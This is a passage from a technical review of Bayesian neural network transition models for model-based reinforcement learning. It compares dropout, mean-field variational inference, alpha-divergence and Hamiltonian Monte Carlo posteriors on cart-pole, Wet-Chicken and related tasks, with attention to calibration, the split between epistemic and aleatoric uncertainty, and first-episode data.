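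That is the reverse of Gal and colleagues' finding, and the policy search is again the most likely reason. Bogoclu and colleagues simulated 50 to 100 trajectories at a time, compared with ten in Deep PILCO, and restarted the optimiser several times. With a steadier search, the refit may lose its main benefit while still describing trajectories that split inaccurately. Bogoclu and colleagues did not test dropout, so the reversal could also come from a difference between ensembles and dropout.

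Their results are less informative about epistemic uncertainty. Trajectory sampling as they describe it draws a new error at every step, so it does not follow one function through a rollout. Their ensemble also averages the five networks' means and, separately, their standard deviations. If two networks predict 1 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, the ensemble predicts 2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, which leaves their disagreement out of the forecast. The comparison does show that a GP with a flexible enough kernel can perform about as well as networks on a few hundred transitions, so the case for using a network on the cart-pole has to be based on running time or the prospect of larger problems.

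### Whether the uncertainty was calibrated

In the abstract of the first version of their paper, Gamboa Higuera and colleagues claimed a model "with calibrated uncertainty", but they dropped the claim from the abstract of the third version. Neither version reports a reliability curve, a calibration loss, or how often outcomes fell inside the predicted intervals. Both show the predicted spread of the underwater robot's movements narrowing as data accumulates. This shows that the predictions became sharper, which would also happen with an overconfident model.

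Gal and colleagues did not measure calibration either, and did not claim to. They plotted the predicted distribution of the pole's angle over the true trajectories at four points in training. After ten episodes, the prediction was very good for the first 13 steps and then diverged from the true trajectories. From episode 26, the model captured the real dynamics. They could have tested calibration properly with data they already had, because each evaluation ran the policy for 25 steps from each of 50 starting states, producing 1,250 transitions that the agent did not learn from.

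A good one-step result would not have shown that the uncertainty in rollouts was right, because of the refit. In the example with the constant bias, the model's one-step distribution is exactly right. After 25 steps with a refit at each one, its 90% interval runs from −0.82 to 0.82, but the true standard deviation is 2.5, so the interval would contain the outcome only 26% of the time.

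## Different approximate posteriors fitted to the same data

Dropout is one way to approximate the posterior over a network's weights. Other methods can give very different error bars for the same network and transitions, which can change the policy because the policy search relies on those error bars. Researchers have also tried mean-field variational inference, α-divergence minimisation and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on transition models. Most of their experiments used thousands of transitions, whereas ten cart-pole episodes provide 250.

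### Mean-field variational inference

Dropout training is variational inference with one particular family of distributions. The mean-field family gives every weight its own Gaussian, independent of all the others:

$$q(w) = \prod_i \mathcal{N}(w_i \mid m_i, v_i).$$

The small cart-pole network with 3,054 weights would need 6,108 numbers, a mean and a variance for each weight. Training adjusts them to maximise

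$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(D \mid w)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big).$$

The first term is larger when weights drawn from $q$ predict the recorded transitions well, and the second grows as $q$ moves away from the prior. Maximising the difference is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $q$ to the posterior, but doesn't require computing the intractable integral $p(D)$. At each step the program draws $w_i = m_i + \sqrt{v_i}\,\xi_i$, with $\xi_i$ from a standard Gaussian, so it can differentiate the result with respect to $m_i$ and $v_i$ and use ordinary gradient descent.

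The fitted $q$ tends to be too narrow. The divergence is an average under $q$, so it becomes very large if $q$ puts probability on weights that have almost no probability under the posterior, but grows much less if $q$ misses weights that are plausible under the posterior. Treating the weights as independent in $q$ makes this worse, because the data often determines a combination of weights without determining each one.

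### α-divergence minimisation

The α-divergence has a parameter that controls how strongly the fit avoids bad weights:

$$D_\alpha[p \,\|\, q] = \frac{1}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}\Big(1 - \int p(w \mid D)^{\alpha}\, q(w)^{1-\alpha}\, dw\Big).$$

Minimising the α-divergence gives variational inference as α approaches 0. At α = 1, the best Gaussian has the same mean and variance as the posterior. Suppose the posterior for one weight has two equal peaks, at −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. Variational inference fits a Gaussian to one peak, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best Gaussian at α = 1 is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1.0, so it covers both peaks and the gap between them, where the posterior has almost no probability.

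Nobody can minimise this divergence directly for a whole network, so the practical method works one transition at a time. It writes $q$ as the prior multiplied by $N$ copies of a Gaussian factor $f(w)$, which represents the average influence of a single transition, and minimises

$$E_\alpha(q) = -\log Z_q - \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\left[\left(\frac{p(s'_n \mid s_n, a_n, w)}{f(w)}\right)^{\alpha}\right],$$

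where $Z_q$ is a normalising constant. To see what α does, ignore $f$ and take a transition to which half of the weights drawn from $q$ assign a likelihood of 1 and the other half a likelihood of one in a million. The term $\frac{1}{\alpha}\log \mathbb{E}[p^\alpha]$ is −0.7 at α = 1, −1.4 at α = 0.5, and −6.9 in the variational limit. The variational objective is thus very sensitive to bad draws, and training removes them by narrowing $q$. At α = 1 the average over draws only has to be good.

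### A random input, and the Wet-Chicken problem

Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2016), in *Learning and Policy Search in Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Bayesian Neural Networks*, applied the method to systems whose randomness is not Gaussian. Their network takes a random number as an extra input:

$$s_{t+1} = s_t + f(s_t, a_t, z_t; W) + \epsilon_t, \qquad z_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \gamma), \quad \epsilon_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma).$$

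The input $z_t$ represents anything that affects the system but is not in the state, such as an unmeasured gust of wind. Because $z_t$ passes through the network, its effect can depend on the state and need not be Gaussian. The weights $W$ represent the epistemic uncertainty, while $z_t$ and $\epsilon_t$ represent the aleatoric uncertainty. The approximate posterior is a product of independent Gaussians, one for each weight and one for the $z_t$ of each recorded transition.

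The main test was Wet-Chicken, a benchmark from 1994. A canoeist paddles on a river 5 units wide and 5 long that ends in a waterfall. The reward rises as the canoe gets closer to the edge, but a canoe that goes over has to start again at the origin. If a canoe is in the middle of the river, 4.5 units downstream, and the canoeist paddles neither upstream nor downstream, its next position is $5 + 2\tau$, with $\tau$ uniform between −1 and 1. Half the time it goes over and returns to 0, and otherwise it lands between 3 and 5. The mean is 2.0, which the canoe cannot reach in that step. A Gaussian with the correct mean and variance puts about half its probability between 0 and 3, where the canoe cannot land.

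Depeweg and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 20 units on 2,500 random transitions, then used them to improve a policy through simulated five-step rollouts. Each rollout kept one set of weights and drew a new $z$ and $\epsilon$ at every step, and they did not refit a Gaussian to the predicted states between steps. For the GP baseline, they also sampled whole functions and used each one for a full rollout, and found that this worked better than PILCO's moment matching.

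Two industrial tasks followed the same procedure. For the gas turbine, an ordinary network fitted to 40,000 readings from 30 sensors stood in for the real turbine. The models received only some of this network's inputs, so the missing ones acted as noise. The industrial benchmark is a simulator with 27 state variables, of which the agent observes five. The models trained on 70,000 transitions, and the policy search looked 75 steps ahead. The table gives the average reward over five runs, where higher is better.

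| Transition model | Wet-Chicken | Gas turbine | Industrial benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network with Gaussian noise | −2.71 | −0.65 | −183.5 |
| BNN, variational inference | −2.67 | −0.45 | −180.2 |
| BNN, α = 0.5 | −2.37 | −0.41 | −174.2 |
| BNN, α = 1 | −2.42 | −0.55 | −171.1 |
| Sparse GP | −3.05 | −0.64 | −285.2 |
| Planner that knows the true system | −2.34 | not available | −145.5 |

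The three BNN rows give the cleanest comparison because they share a model and a dataset and differ only in α. On Wet-Chicken, moving from variational inference to α = 0.5 closed most of the gap to the planner, and the standard error fell from 0.10 to 0.01. On the turbine, these two settings differ by 0.04, which is about the size of the standard errors.

The comparison with the ordinary network is less informative about weight uncertainty, because that network lacked both weight uncertainty and the random input. With 2,500 transitions and fewer than 600 weights, much of the BNN's advantage on Wet-Chicken could have come from modelling the two-peaked noise. Depeweg and colleagues did not include a network with the random input and fixed weights, which would have settled this. The GP was also at a disadvantage because it used Gaussian noise and summarised the data with 150 representative points.

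Average accuracy gave little indication of which model would lead to a good policy. On Wet-Chicken, the ordinary network had the lowest squared error, 1.29 against 1.35 for α = 0.5. But its log-likelihood, which scores the whole predicted distribution, was worse, at −1.76 against −1.06. Predicting the mean position minimizes squared error, even if the canoe never lands there.

Depeweg and colleagues also showed how variational inference can lose the shape of the noise. In a one-dimensional problem, the output followed $10\sin x$ or $10\cos x$ with equal probability. They drew $z$ from its prior instead of fitting a separate $z$ for each data point. Variational inference and α = 0.5 had almost the same root-mean-square error (5.12 and 5.14), but their log-likelihoods were −3.05 and −2.10. The variational fit had a single broad peak, while α = 0.5 found both branches. This happened because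 variational inference is sensitive to bad draws, and any fixed value of $z$ leads to the wrong branch for about half of the data points.

### Splitting the predicted spread

For a model with a random input, the variance of the next state separates into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(s') = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_W\big(\mathbb{E}[s' \mid W]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_W\big[\mathrm{Var}(s' \mid W)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}.$$

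To estimate the epistemic and aleatoric variance, a program draws several sets of weights from the posterior, simulates many values of $z$ and $\epsilon$ with each set, and compares the variation between sets with the variation within them. In the canoe example, suppose that half of the weight sets give a 40% chance of going over the waterfall and the other half give a 60% chance. The mean next positions are then 2.4 and 1.6, so the epistemic variance is 0.16. The variance within each group averages 4.01, so almost all of the spread is aleatoric.

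*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) used this split and an entropy-based version, whose epistemic part is $H[s'] - \mathbb{E}_W[H(s' \mid W)]$. The entropy version measures how much the agent would learn about the weights by observing the next state, so it suits choosing where to collect data. On Wet-Chicken, training started with 7,500 transitions and added new points over 150 rounds. Choosing these points by epistemic uncertainty gave a test log-likelihood of 1.18, compared with 0.57 for total uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty peaked by the waterfall, where the motion is harder to learn, rather than simply where data was most scarce.

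The same group used the split to discourage model exploitation. They added a penalty to the policy's expected cost $\mathbb{E}[C]$:

$$J = \mathbb{E}[C] + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sqrt{\beta^2 \,\mathrm{Var}_{\text{epistemic}}(c_t) + \gamma^2 \,\mathrm{Var}_{\text{aleatoric}}(c_t)}.$$

Here $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the weight of each kind of uncertainty. On the industrial benchmark, a policy trained without the penalty did worse on the real system than in the model, and the gap widened after about 20 steps. With $\beta = 4$ and $\gamma = 0$, the predicted and real costs were close, and the real cost was lower. On a wind-turbine simulator, a large aleatoric penalty gave the best results and kept the policy out of turbulent conditions.

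The epistemic term equals the expected squared gap between predicted and real costs if the true system is a random draw from the approximate posterior, so a posterior that is too narrow makes the penalty too small. In one-dimensional tests, α = 1 split the uncertainty in nearly the same way as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which Depeweg and colleagues treated as the gold standard, but α = 0.5 and variational inference did not. Yet α = 0.5 had produced the best policies on two of the three tasks in the 2016 experiments, so a posterior can support a good policy and still split the uncertainty wrongly.

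*Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Yacoby, Pan and Doshi-Velez, 2019) explains that the split is fragile because the weights and the random inputs can change together without changing the fit. In its simplest example, the network has one hidden unit, which outputs $W(x + z)$ for a positive signal. Replacing $W$ by $W/C$ and each $z$ by $(C-1)x + Cz$ gives exactly the same output for every training point. With a true $W$ of 1 and $C = 0.8$, the new weight is 1.25 and the new random input is $-0.2x + 0.8z$. At a new input, $z$ comes from the prior and no longer compensates for the larger weight. At $x = 3$, the model therefore predicts 3.75 on average instead of 3, and it overstates the noise by 25%.

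The posterior can give the wrong version a higher probability than the right one. Suppose $z$ has variance 1 and the average of $x^2$ is 4. The altered random inputs then have an average square of 0.80, so their log-probability under the prior on $z$ is higher by 0.10 per data point. Under a standard Gaussian prior, the larger weight lowers the log-probability by 0.28, but only once. From three data points on, the wrong version therefore has the higher posterior probability on average, and the difference grows with each new point. Yacoby and colleagues prove that this happens for any bounded prior on the weight. Their theorem concerns the most probable combination of weights and random inputs, and they leave open whether the exact predictive distribution has the same problem.

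The problem also appeared in practice. Mean-field variational inference produced splits unlike those from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and its fitted values of $z$ depended on $x$, although the model assumes they are independent. Adding a penalty on this dependence during training gave splits close to those from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and better test scores on most datasets. These experiments used only variational inference, so they do not show how severe the same trade is with α = 1.

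### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) does not fit a formula to the posterior. It produces a set of weight vectors that, in the long run, appear as often as the posterior says they should. It treats the weights as the position of a particle on a landscape whose height is $U(w) = -\log p(D \mid w) - \log p(w)$, so good weights lie in the valleys. One round goes like this:

1. Give the particle a random momentum $r$.
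2. Simulate its motion for several small steps, using the gradient of $U$ as the force.
3. Accept the new position with a probability that corrects for errors in the simulation. Otherwise keep the old position.
4. Record the position and return to step 1.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) discards the first rounds, called the burn-in, because the particle may have started far from any valley. Momentum carries the particle a long way in each round, so it explores faster than a random walk would. However, every small step requires the gradient over the whole dataset. This takes a lot of computation for 70,000 transitions but little for 250, so HMC should be most practical when data is scarce.

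Stochastic-gradient HMC computes each step from a small random batch of data. The batches add noise to the force, which would heat the particle up and scatter it too widely, so the method adds friction:

$$\Delta w = \epsilon M^{-1} r, \qquad \Delta r = -\epsilon \nabla \tilde{U}(w) - \epsilon C M^{-1} r + \mathcal{N}\big(0,\, 2\epsilon(C - \hat{B})\big).$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the step size, $M$ the particle's mass, $\nabla \tilde U$ the gradient computed on the batch, $C$ the friction and $\hat B$ an estimate of the noise that batching adds to the gradient. The method usually omits the accept-or-reject step, so the samples depend on the step size as well as on the posterior.

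### A toy system with few observations

*Bayes-Adaptive Deep Model-Based Policy Optimisation* (Hoang and Ngo, 2020) compared stochastic-gradient HMC with ensembles of 5, 10 or 20 networks with different starting weights, on a one-dimensional transition function with only a few observations. Both methods used networks with two hidden layers of 50 units. Away from the data, the HMC samples spread out, but the ensemble members gave almost the same predictions even when there were 20 of them, so the ensemble would have shown hardly any epistemic uncertainty there.

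The toy result supports only limited conclusions. Hoang and Ngo showed it as a plot, without a calibration score or any measure of how often the true function fell inside the spread. A sampler that scattered its functions at random would also look better than a collapsed ensemble in such a plot. The collapse may also depend on the training setup. All the ensemble members minimised the same objective, including the same penalty for departing from the prior, which could have drawn them to similar functions. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, fitted ten networks to four noisy points from a sine curve, and those networks did disagree between the points. The toy problem is also one-dimensional, so there are only two directions away from the data, whereas a cart-pole model has five inputs.

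Hoang and Ngo's larger experiments do not fill the gap. On simulated walking and swimming robots, averaged over three runs, their HMC model beat the ensemble when they paired it with a policy that had a memory. Part of the gain came from the memory, because the same model did worse with an ordinary policy. On most of these tasks the agent collected 2,000 transitions per round for 20 to 40 rounds, which is far more data than a few episodes provide. They also changed the step size between tasks, from 1 to 25. On a 500-step version of Hopper, the results varied with the step size, so the model's uncertainty estimates partly depend on tuning. They attributed the variation to a sampler that had not yet converged.

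### Safety guarantees from two posteriors

Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks*, fitted two approximate posteriors to data from the same navigation task and compared the safety guarantees that followed. A small simulated vehicle had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. Its state had four variables (position and velocity in the plane) and its action had two. For each starting state, they computed a lower bound on the probability that the vehicle would succeed:

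1. Divide the state space into small cells. At the final time step, give goal cells the value 1 and all others 0.
2. Go back one time step. For each cell, find regions of weights that send every state in the cell to places with a known minimum value.
3. Multiply the posterior probability of each region by that minimum value and add the results. The sum is the cell's new value.
4. Repeat back to the start of the episode.

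The calculation assumes the worst state in each cell at every step, so its result never exceeds the success probability that the BNN itself implies.

| | Simulated success rate | Average lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy, variational posterior | 0.832 | 0.399 |
| Learned policy, HMC posterior | 0.789 | 0.212 |
| Policy optimised for the bound, variational posterior | 1.00 | 0.762 |
| Policy optimised for the bound, HMC posterior | 0.94 | 0.789 |

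For the learned policies, the variational bound was 1.88 times the HMC bound. Wicker and colleagues attribute this to the variational posterior's epistemic uncertainty, which was 5 to 10 times smaller than the HMC posterior's, and note that variational inference is known to underestimate uncertainty.

These lower bounds can't be ranked by size, because each one bounds the success probability under its own posterior. Suppose the vehicle has to pass through a gap that extends 0.2 m to either side of its predicted path. A model that predicts errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 m gives a success probability of 0.9999, and one that predicts 0.2 m gives 0.68. If the real standard deviation is 0.2 m, the vehicle hits the wall about a third of the time, and the first model's guarantee is false. If it is 0.05 m, both guarantees hold, but the second is loose. Finding out which case applies requires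 testing the model on real transitions. An earlier version, *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2021), used only variational inference in its experiments. It had already noted that such bounds hold only for the specific network used to compute them.

The experiment does not settle which posterior was closer to the truth. The vehicle's real motion follows simple linear equations, so a confident model could have been right. Wicker and colleagues did not report how often real outcomes fell inside either model's intervals. The success rates may not be an independent check, because the paper describes the plotted runs as simulations of the BNN in one place and of the real environment in another. According to the appendix, the method labelled variational was SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights that ordinary training passes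 through and uses no prior over the weights. The factor of 1.88 therefore compares HMC with SWAG and cannot be attributed to the mean-field approximation.

Both guarantees also rely on a calculation that draws new weights at every time step, as if model errors were independent. In the earlier example of a constant unknown bias, that assumption made the predicted spread after 25 steps five times too small. Even the HMC bound could be too optimistic for a vehicle whose model is wrong in the same direction at every step.

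### Uncertainty between two groups of data

Some approximate posteriors cannot represent high uncertainty where it is needed, however carefully they are fitted. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2020) proved this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*.

The argument is short for dropout on the hidden units. Unit $j$ receives the signal $u_j \cdot x + c_j$, has output weight $v_j$, and is off with probability $p$. The variance of the network's output is

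$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] = p(1-p)\sum_j v_j^2 \,\max(0,\, u_j \cdot x + c_j)^2.$$

Each term in the sum is a convex function of $x$, meaning its graph never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points. A sum of convex functions is also convex. So if the variance is small at two groups of data, it is small everywhere on the line between them, because it can't exceed the larger of the two values.

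A slightly weaker rule applies to mean-field Gaussians. It concerns two points on a line through the origin, one on each side, and a third point between them that is nearer to the origin than either. Each hidden unit adds no more variance at the third point than at one or other of the two ends, so the total variance there is at most the sum of the variances at the ends. If the network's standard deviation is 0.05 at both groups of data, it can be at most about 0.07 in the middle, however wide the gap. Foong and colleagues found strong evidence that the exact posterior does become more uncertain in such gaps, so the approximation is at fault, not the network.

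Cart-pole data could easily have this kind of gap. The pole spends much of its time hanging down and, once the policy starts to work, much of its time upright, but it passes quickly through the angles between. A model that is overconfident at those angles would mislead the policy about the swing itself.

The theorem does not apply to networks with two or more hidden layers. Foong and colleagues proved that, in these networks, dropout and mean-field distributions can represent uncertainty in a gap, but in their experiments variational inference often failed to find such a solution. Depeweg and colleagues found one in a 2017 experiment. They drew 750 inputs from three groups centred on −4, 0 and 4, and fitted a network with two hidden layers and independent Gaussians over the weights, using α = 1. The epistemic uncertainty rose in the gaps between the groups. The distributions were thus flexible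 enough to represent this uncertainty, and whether the fitted network did so depended on the fitting method.

### The epistemic uncertainty hole

Epistemic uncertainty should fall as data accumulates and rise with the number of weights, because a larger network can fit the same data in more ways. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, tested both expectations on image classifiers. They trained ensembles of ten networks and dropout networks with a rate of 0.5 on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), varying the sizes of the network and training set. They measured epistemic uncertainty with the entropy formula and scaled it to between 0 and 1.

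On MNIST, uncertainty fell with more data, as expected, but it also fell as the networks grew. On CIFAR-10, uncertainty was low for large networks trained on little data, which should have been the most uncertain. Fellaji and Pennerath call this low uncertainty the epistemic uncertainty hole. In a separate test with ensembles of a larger image network, uncertainty rose as the training set grew towards 1,000 images and fell only after that. Below 1,000 images, it was about the same for correct and incorrect classifications, so it could not be used to detect mistakes. Accuracy did not drop in the large networks, so an accuracy test would not reveal the loss of uncertainty.

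The hole also affected the recognition of unfamiliar inputs. Fellaji and Pennerath tested whether epistemic uncertainty could distinguish photographs of house numbers from the images the CIFAR-10 networks were trained to recognise. It did worse than guessing for large networks trained on little data, because the networks disagreed less about the house numbers than about the familiar images. It also did worse than guessing for small networks trained on a lot of data, which Fellaji and Pennerath could not explain.

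Kirsch proposes that wide networks act as implicit ensembles. He starts with an explicit ensemble of ensembles. If the predictions of single networks have a variance of 1 at some input, the averages of groups of 64 networks have a variance of 1/64. Ten such groups will agree closely even though the networks inside them disagree just as much as before. Kirsch suggests that a wide network similarly averages over many internal parts, which hides their disagreement from the output. If so, the uncertainty might be recoverable.

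To test this, Kirsch took one wide network trained on MNIST and searched for ten different subsets of its weights that each classified the training digits well. The ten sub-networks disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks of the same width. Kirsch acknowledges that this result is consistent with implicit ensembling but does not prove it. The search favored subsets that differed from one another, so it might have created some of the diversity it found. The explanation also concerns width, and does not obviously explain why uncertainty rose with the first 1,000 images.

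Neither Fellaji and Pennerath nor Kirsch tested a transition model. Kirsch's sine-curve example is a regression problem, but its collapse came from explicitly averaging groups of networks, not from widening a single network. Results from classifiers may also not carry over to transition models, because the number of classes limits a classifier's uncertainty, while the disagreement between predicted next states has no limit. Fellaji and Pennerath also did not try HMC, mean-field Gaussians or α-divergences. The question is still worth testing because transition models for scarce data often fall within the range of model and data sizes where the hole appeared. Gal and colleagues' cart-pole network, for example, had at least 168 weights for every transition it trained on. A direct test would fit networks of several widths to 25, 250 and 2,500 transitions and measure their disagreement on states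 that the agent has not visited.

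## The first episode with no earlier data

After one cart-pole episode the agent has only 25 transitions to learn from, and the policy it tries next depends on the model it fits to them. The network that Gal and colleagues used had two hidden layers of 200 units, which meant fitting 42,204 weights and biases to the episode's 100 target numbers. The fitted model predicted the true trajectories poorly, and the policy trained on it left the pole swinging below the cart. Several faults could produce that result, and they need different remedies.

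### What 100 numbers can settle

Near any set of weights that fits the data, 100 targets can constrain at most 100 directions in weight space. Small changes along the other 42,104 directions barely affect the fit, so the posterior in those directions stays close to the prior. This does little harm near the recorded transitions, where predictions depend mostly on the constrained directions. Predictions further away also depend on the unconstrained directions, so the forecast for an untried push comes largely from the prior.

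With no data, Bayes' rule requires the model to predict from its prior. It is worse if the model also returns to the prior at the recorded transitions. Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) proved in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* that this happens with mean-field variational inference. As a network gets wider, the predictions of the best mean-field approximation converge to those of the prior, while the exact posterior continues to follow the data. The theorem covers any fixed dataset with Gaussian noise and any number of layers, provided that the activation function is odd, meaning that reversing the sign of its input reverses the sign of its output. The tanh function is odd, and so is the sigmoid that Gal and colleagues used, apart from a constant that the theorem allows.

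The average prediction shrinks because the fit has a limited budget. With an odd activation, a hidden unit adds nothing to the average output unless training shifts the average weights both into it and out of it. Every shift adds to the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior, and the best approximation never spends more divergence than it gains in fit over the prior itself. That gain has a limit that does not depend on the width. For one hidden layer of $M$ units, $D$ inputs and a prior centred on zero, the bound is

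$$\big\|\mathbb{E}_q[f(x)]\big\| \le \frac{2}{3}\sqrt{\frac{1 + \|x\|^2/D}{M}}\;\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p).$$

With the divergence capped, 100 times as many units cut the largest possible average output by a factor of ten.

The spread of the predictions also goes back to the prior, as a simplified network shows. Only its output weights are uncertain, each of its $M$ hidden units outputs 1 or −1 at some input, and the sum is divided by $\sqrt{M}$, so the prior standard deviation of the prediction is 1. After 25 observations of the output at that input, with noise of standard deviation 0.1, the exact posterior narrows the prediction to a standard deviation of 0.02 by correlating the weights, so that an error in one cancels errors in the others. The mean-field approximation treats the weights as independent, so their errors cannot cancel in this way. Each weight has to become narrow separately,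 which increases the divergence from the prior by an amount that grows with $M$. The mean-field standard deviation is 0.27 with 200 units, 0.71 with 2,500 and 0.99 with 100,000.

Coker and colleagues fitted single-layer networks to two points with values −1 and 1. Above a width of about 1,000, the average prediction was within roughly 0.01 of the prior's. On two small real datasets, tanh networks fitted the data worse as they got wider. The theorem does not extend to ReLU networks, and Coker and colleagues construct a dataset from which a very wide one does learn. On the datasets they tried, though, ReLU networks also generally fitted worse as they got wider.

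This does not prove that a mean-field model would ignore a cart-pole episode. The guarantee requires $N^{L+1}$ to be small compared with the width, for $N$ observations and $L$ hidden layers. With 25 observations and two hidden layers, $N^{L+1}$ is 15,625, far more than the width of 200. Coker and colleagues call their bounds too loose for the widths people normally train, and Deep PILCO used dropout, which the theorem does not cover. The theorem is still a reason to expect underfitting from a wide mean-field network and to try a narrower one first. Practitioners also give the divergence term less weight, which often improves the fit but means that the result no longer approximates the stated posterior. HMC avoids the mean-field restriction and is practical at this size.

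### A path that hides the effect of the action

More accurate inference cannot supply information that the episode never collected. A system with one state variable shows the problem. Its next state is $x' = ax + bu$ plus noise, with true values $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, and the agent collects its data with the fixed policy $u = -0.4x$. Both coefficients have a prior with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose that over the 25 transitions $x$ is typically about 1 and that the noise has a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.5, so $\sum x^2/\sigma^2 = 100$. The posterior precision, the inverse of the covariance, is then

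$$\Lambda = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} + 100\begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.4\\ -0.4 & 0.16\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}101 & -40\\ -40 & 17\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the noise averages out, the posterior mean is

$$\Lambda^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}80\\ -32\end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix}0.68\\ -0.27\end{pmatrix}.$$

The estimate of $b$ has the wrong sign. Under this policy, the data determines only the factor by which the state shrinks at each step, $a - 0.4b = 0.8$, and infinitely many pairs of coefficients give 0.8. The estimate therefore depends on the prior, under which the pair closest to zero is the most probable.

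The model is accurate on the training path. At $x = 1$ and $u = -0.4$ it predicts 0.79, and the true value is 0.80. Off the path, at $x = 1$ and $u = -1$, it predicts 0.96 when the true value is 0.5. The exact posterior has a standard deviation of 0.57 there, so the error is within one standard deviation. The mean-field approximation keeps the same mean but only the diagonal of the precision matrix, which reduces the standard deviation to 0.26 and understates the uncertainty where the agent has no data. On the path it overstates the uncertainty, with a standard deviation of 0.14 compared with 0.10 for the exact posterior.

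Collecting more data with the same policy makes this worse. With 100 times as many transitions, the prediction at $u = -1$ is still 0.97. The exact standard deviation is still 0.56, but the mean-field one has fallen to 0.03, so the true value is 17 mean-field standard deviations from the prediction.

Control theorists have known of this problem for decades. *Statistical Learning Theory for Control*, a 2022 survey, shows that no amount of data from a policy of the form $u = Kx$ can separate the effect of the state from that of the action, and that adding random noise to the actions makes it possible to separate them. *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee, 2026) calls a change in the coefficients invisible if it leaves the data under the current policy unchanged. In the example, raising $a$ by 0.4 and $b$ by 1 is invisible.

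The same thing happens to networks. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) prove in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* that when all training inputs lie on a flat surface, as the five cart-pole inputs do under any linear policy, the exact posterior of the first-layer weights equals the prior in the direction perpendicular to the surface. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights instead sets the weights to zero in that direction. In the linear example, this means treating the untried push as the nearest point on the path, about $x = 1.21$ and $u = -0.48$, and predicting 0.97.

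Izmailov and colleagues regard the exact posterior's behaviour as a defect, and on images it was one. A BNN sampled with HMC correctly classified 44% of photographs with one kind of corruption, against 69% for an ordinarily trained network, although the BNN was better on clean photographs. The researchers expect similar trouble when the training set is extremely small, and they propose a prior with low variance in directions in which the training inputs do not vary. This suits a classifier, which should ignore a pixel that was always black in training. In a transition model it would be a mistake, because the model would be nearly certain that the untried push leads to 0.97, and an agent should be unsure about an action it has never tried.

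Random actions in the first episode remove most of the difficulty. The table compares three ways of collecting the data in the linear example, with the same states and amount of noise.

| Actions in the first episode | Estimated $a$ | Estimated $b$ | Prediction at $x=1$, $u=-1$ | Exact standard deviation | Mean-field standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u = -0.4x$ | 0.68 | −0.27 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
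| $u = -0.4x$ plus noise a third the size of the state | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Random, as large as the state | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

In the last row the actions are uncorrelated with the states, so the off-diagonal entries of the precision matrix are zero and the mean-field approximation is exact. Deep PILCO started with an episode of random actions, so something else must explain its poor first model.

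The likely cause is that random pushes, as with PILCO, rarely bring the pole upright, where the cart-pole behaves differently. According to the equations of motion that Gal and colleagues simulated, a push of one newton changes the pole's angular acceleration by −4 rad/s² when it hangs down and by +4 rad/s² when it stands upright. A model that extends the effect it learned at the bottom to the top gets the sign wrong, just as the linear model did.

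### Noise and ignorance confused

Gal and colleagues fixed the noise level in advance, which was reasonable because their simulation had no noise. Other transition models learn it. The network outputs a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$ for every input $x$ (here the state and action together), and training minimises the negative log-likelihood

$$\frac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2(x) + \frac{(s' - \mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)},$$

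summed over the transitions. The variance is meant to capture the randomness of the system, but all the training procedure can see is the gap between prediction and outcome.

With little data and many parameters, that gap disappears. For a single transition with error $r$, the loss is lowest when the variance is $r^2$. The loss is then $\frac{1}{2}\log r^2 + \frac{1}{2}$, which falls without limit as $r$ approaches zero. A network with 422 parameters for every target can fit all the targets exactly and so drive its variance towards zero, however noisy the system is. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, observed this in large networks, whose predicted variances shrank almost to zero and were useless on new data unless corrected with a held-out dataset.

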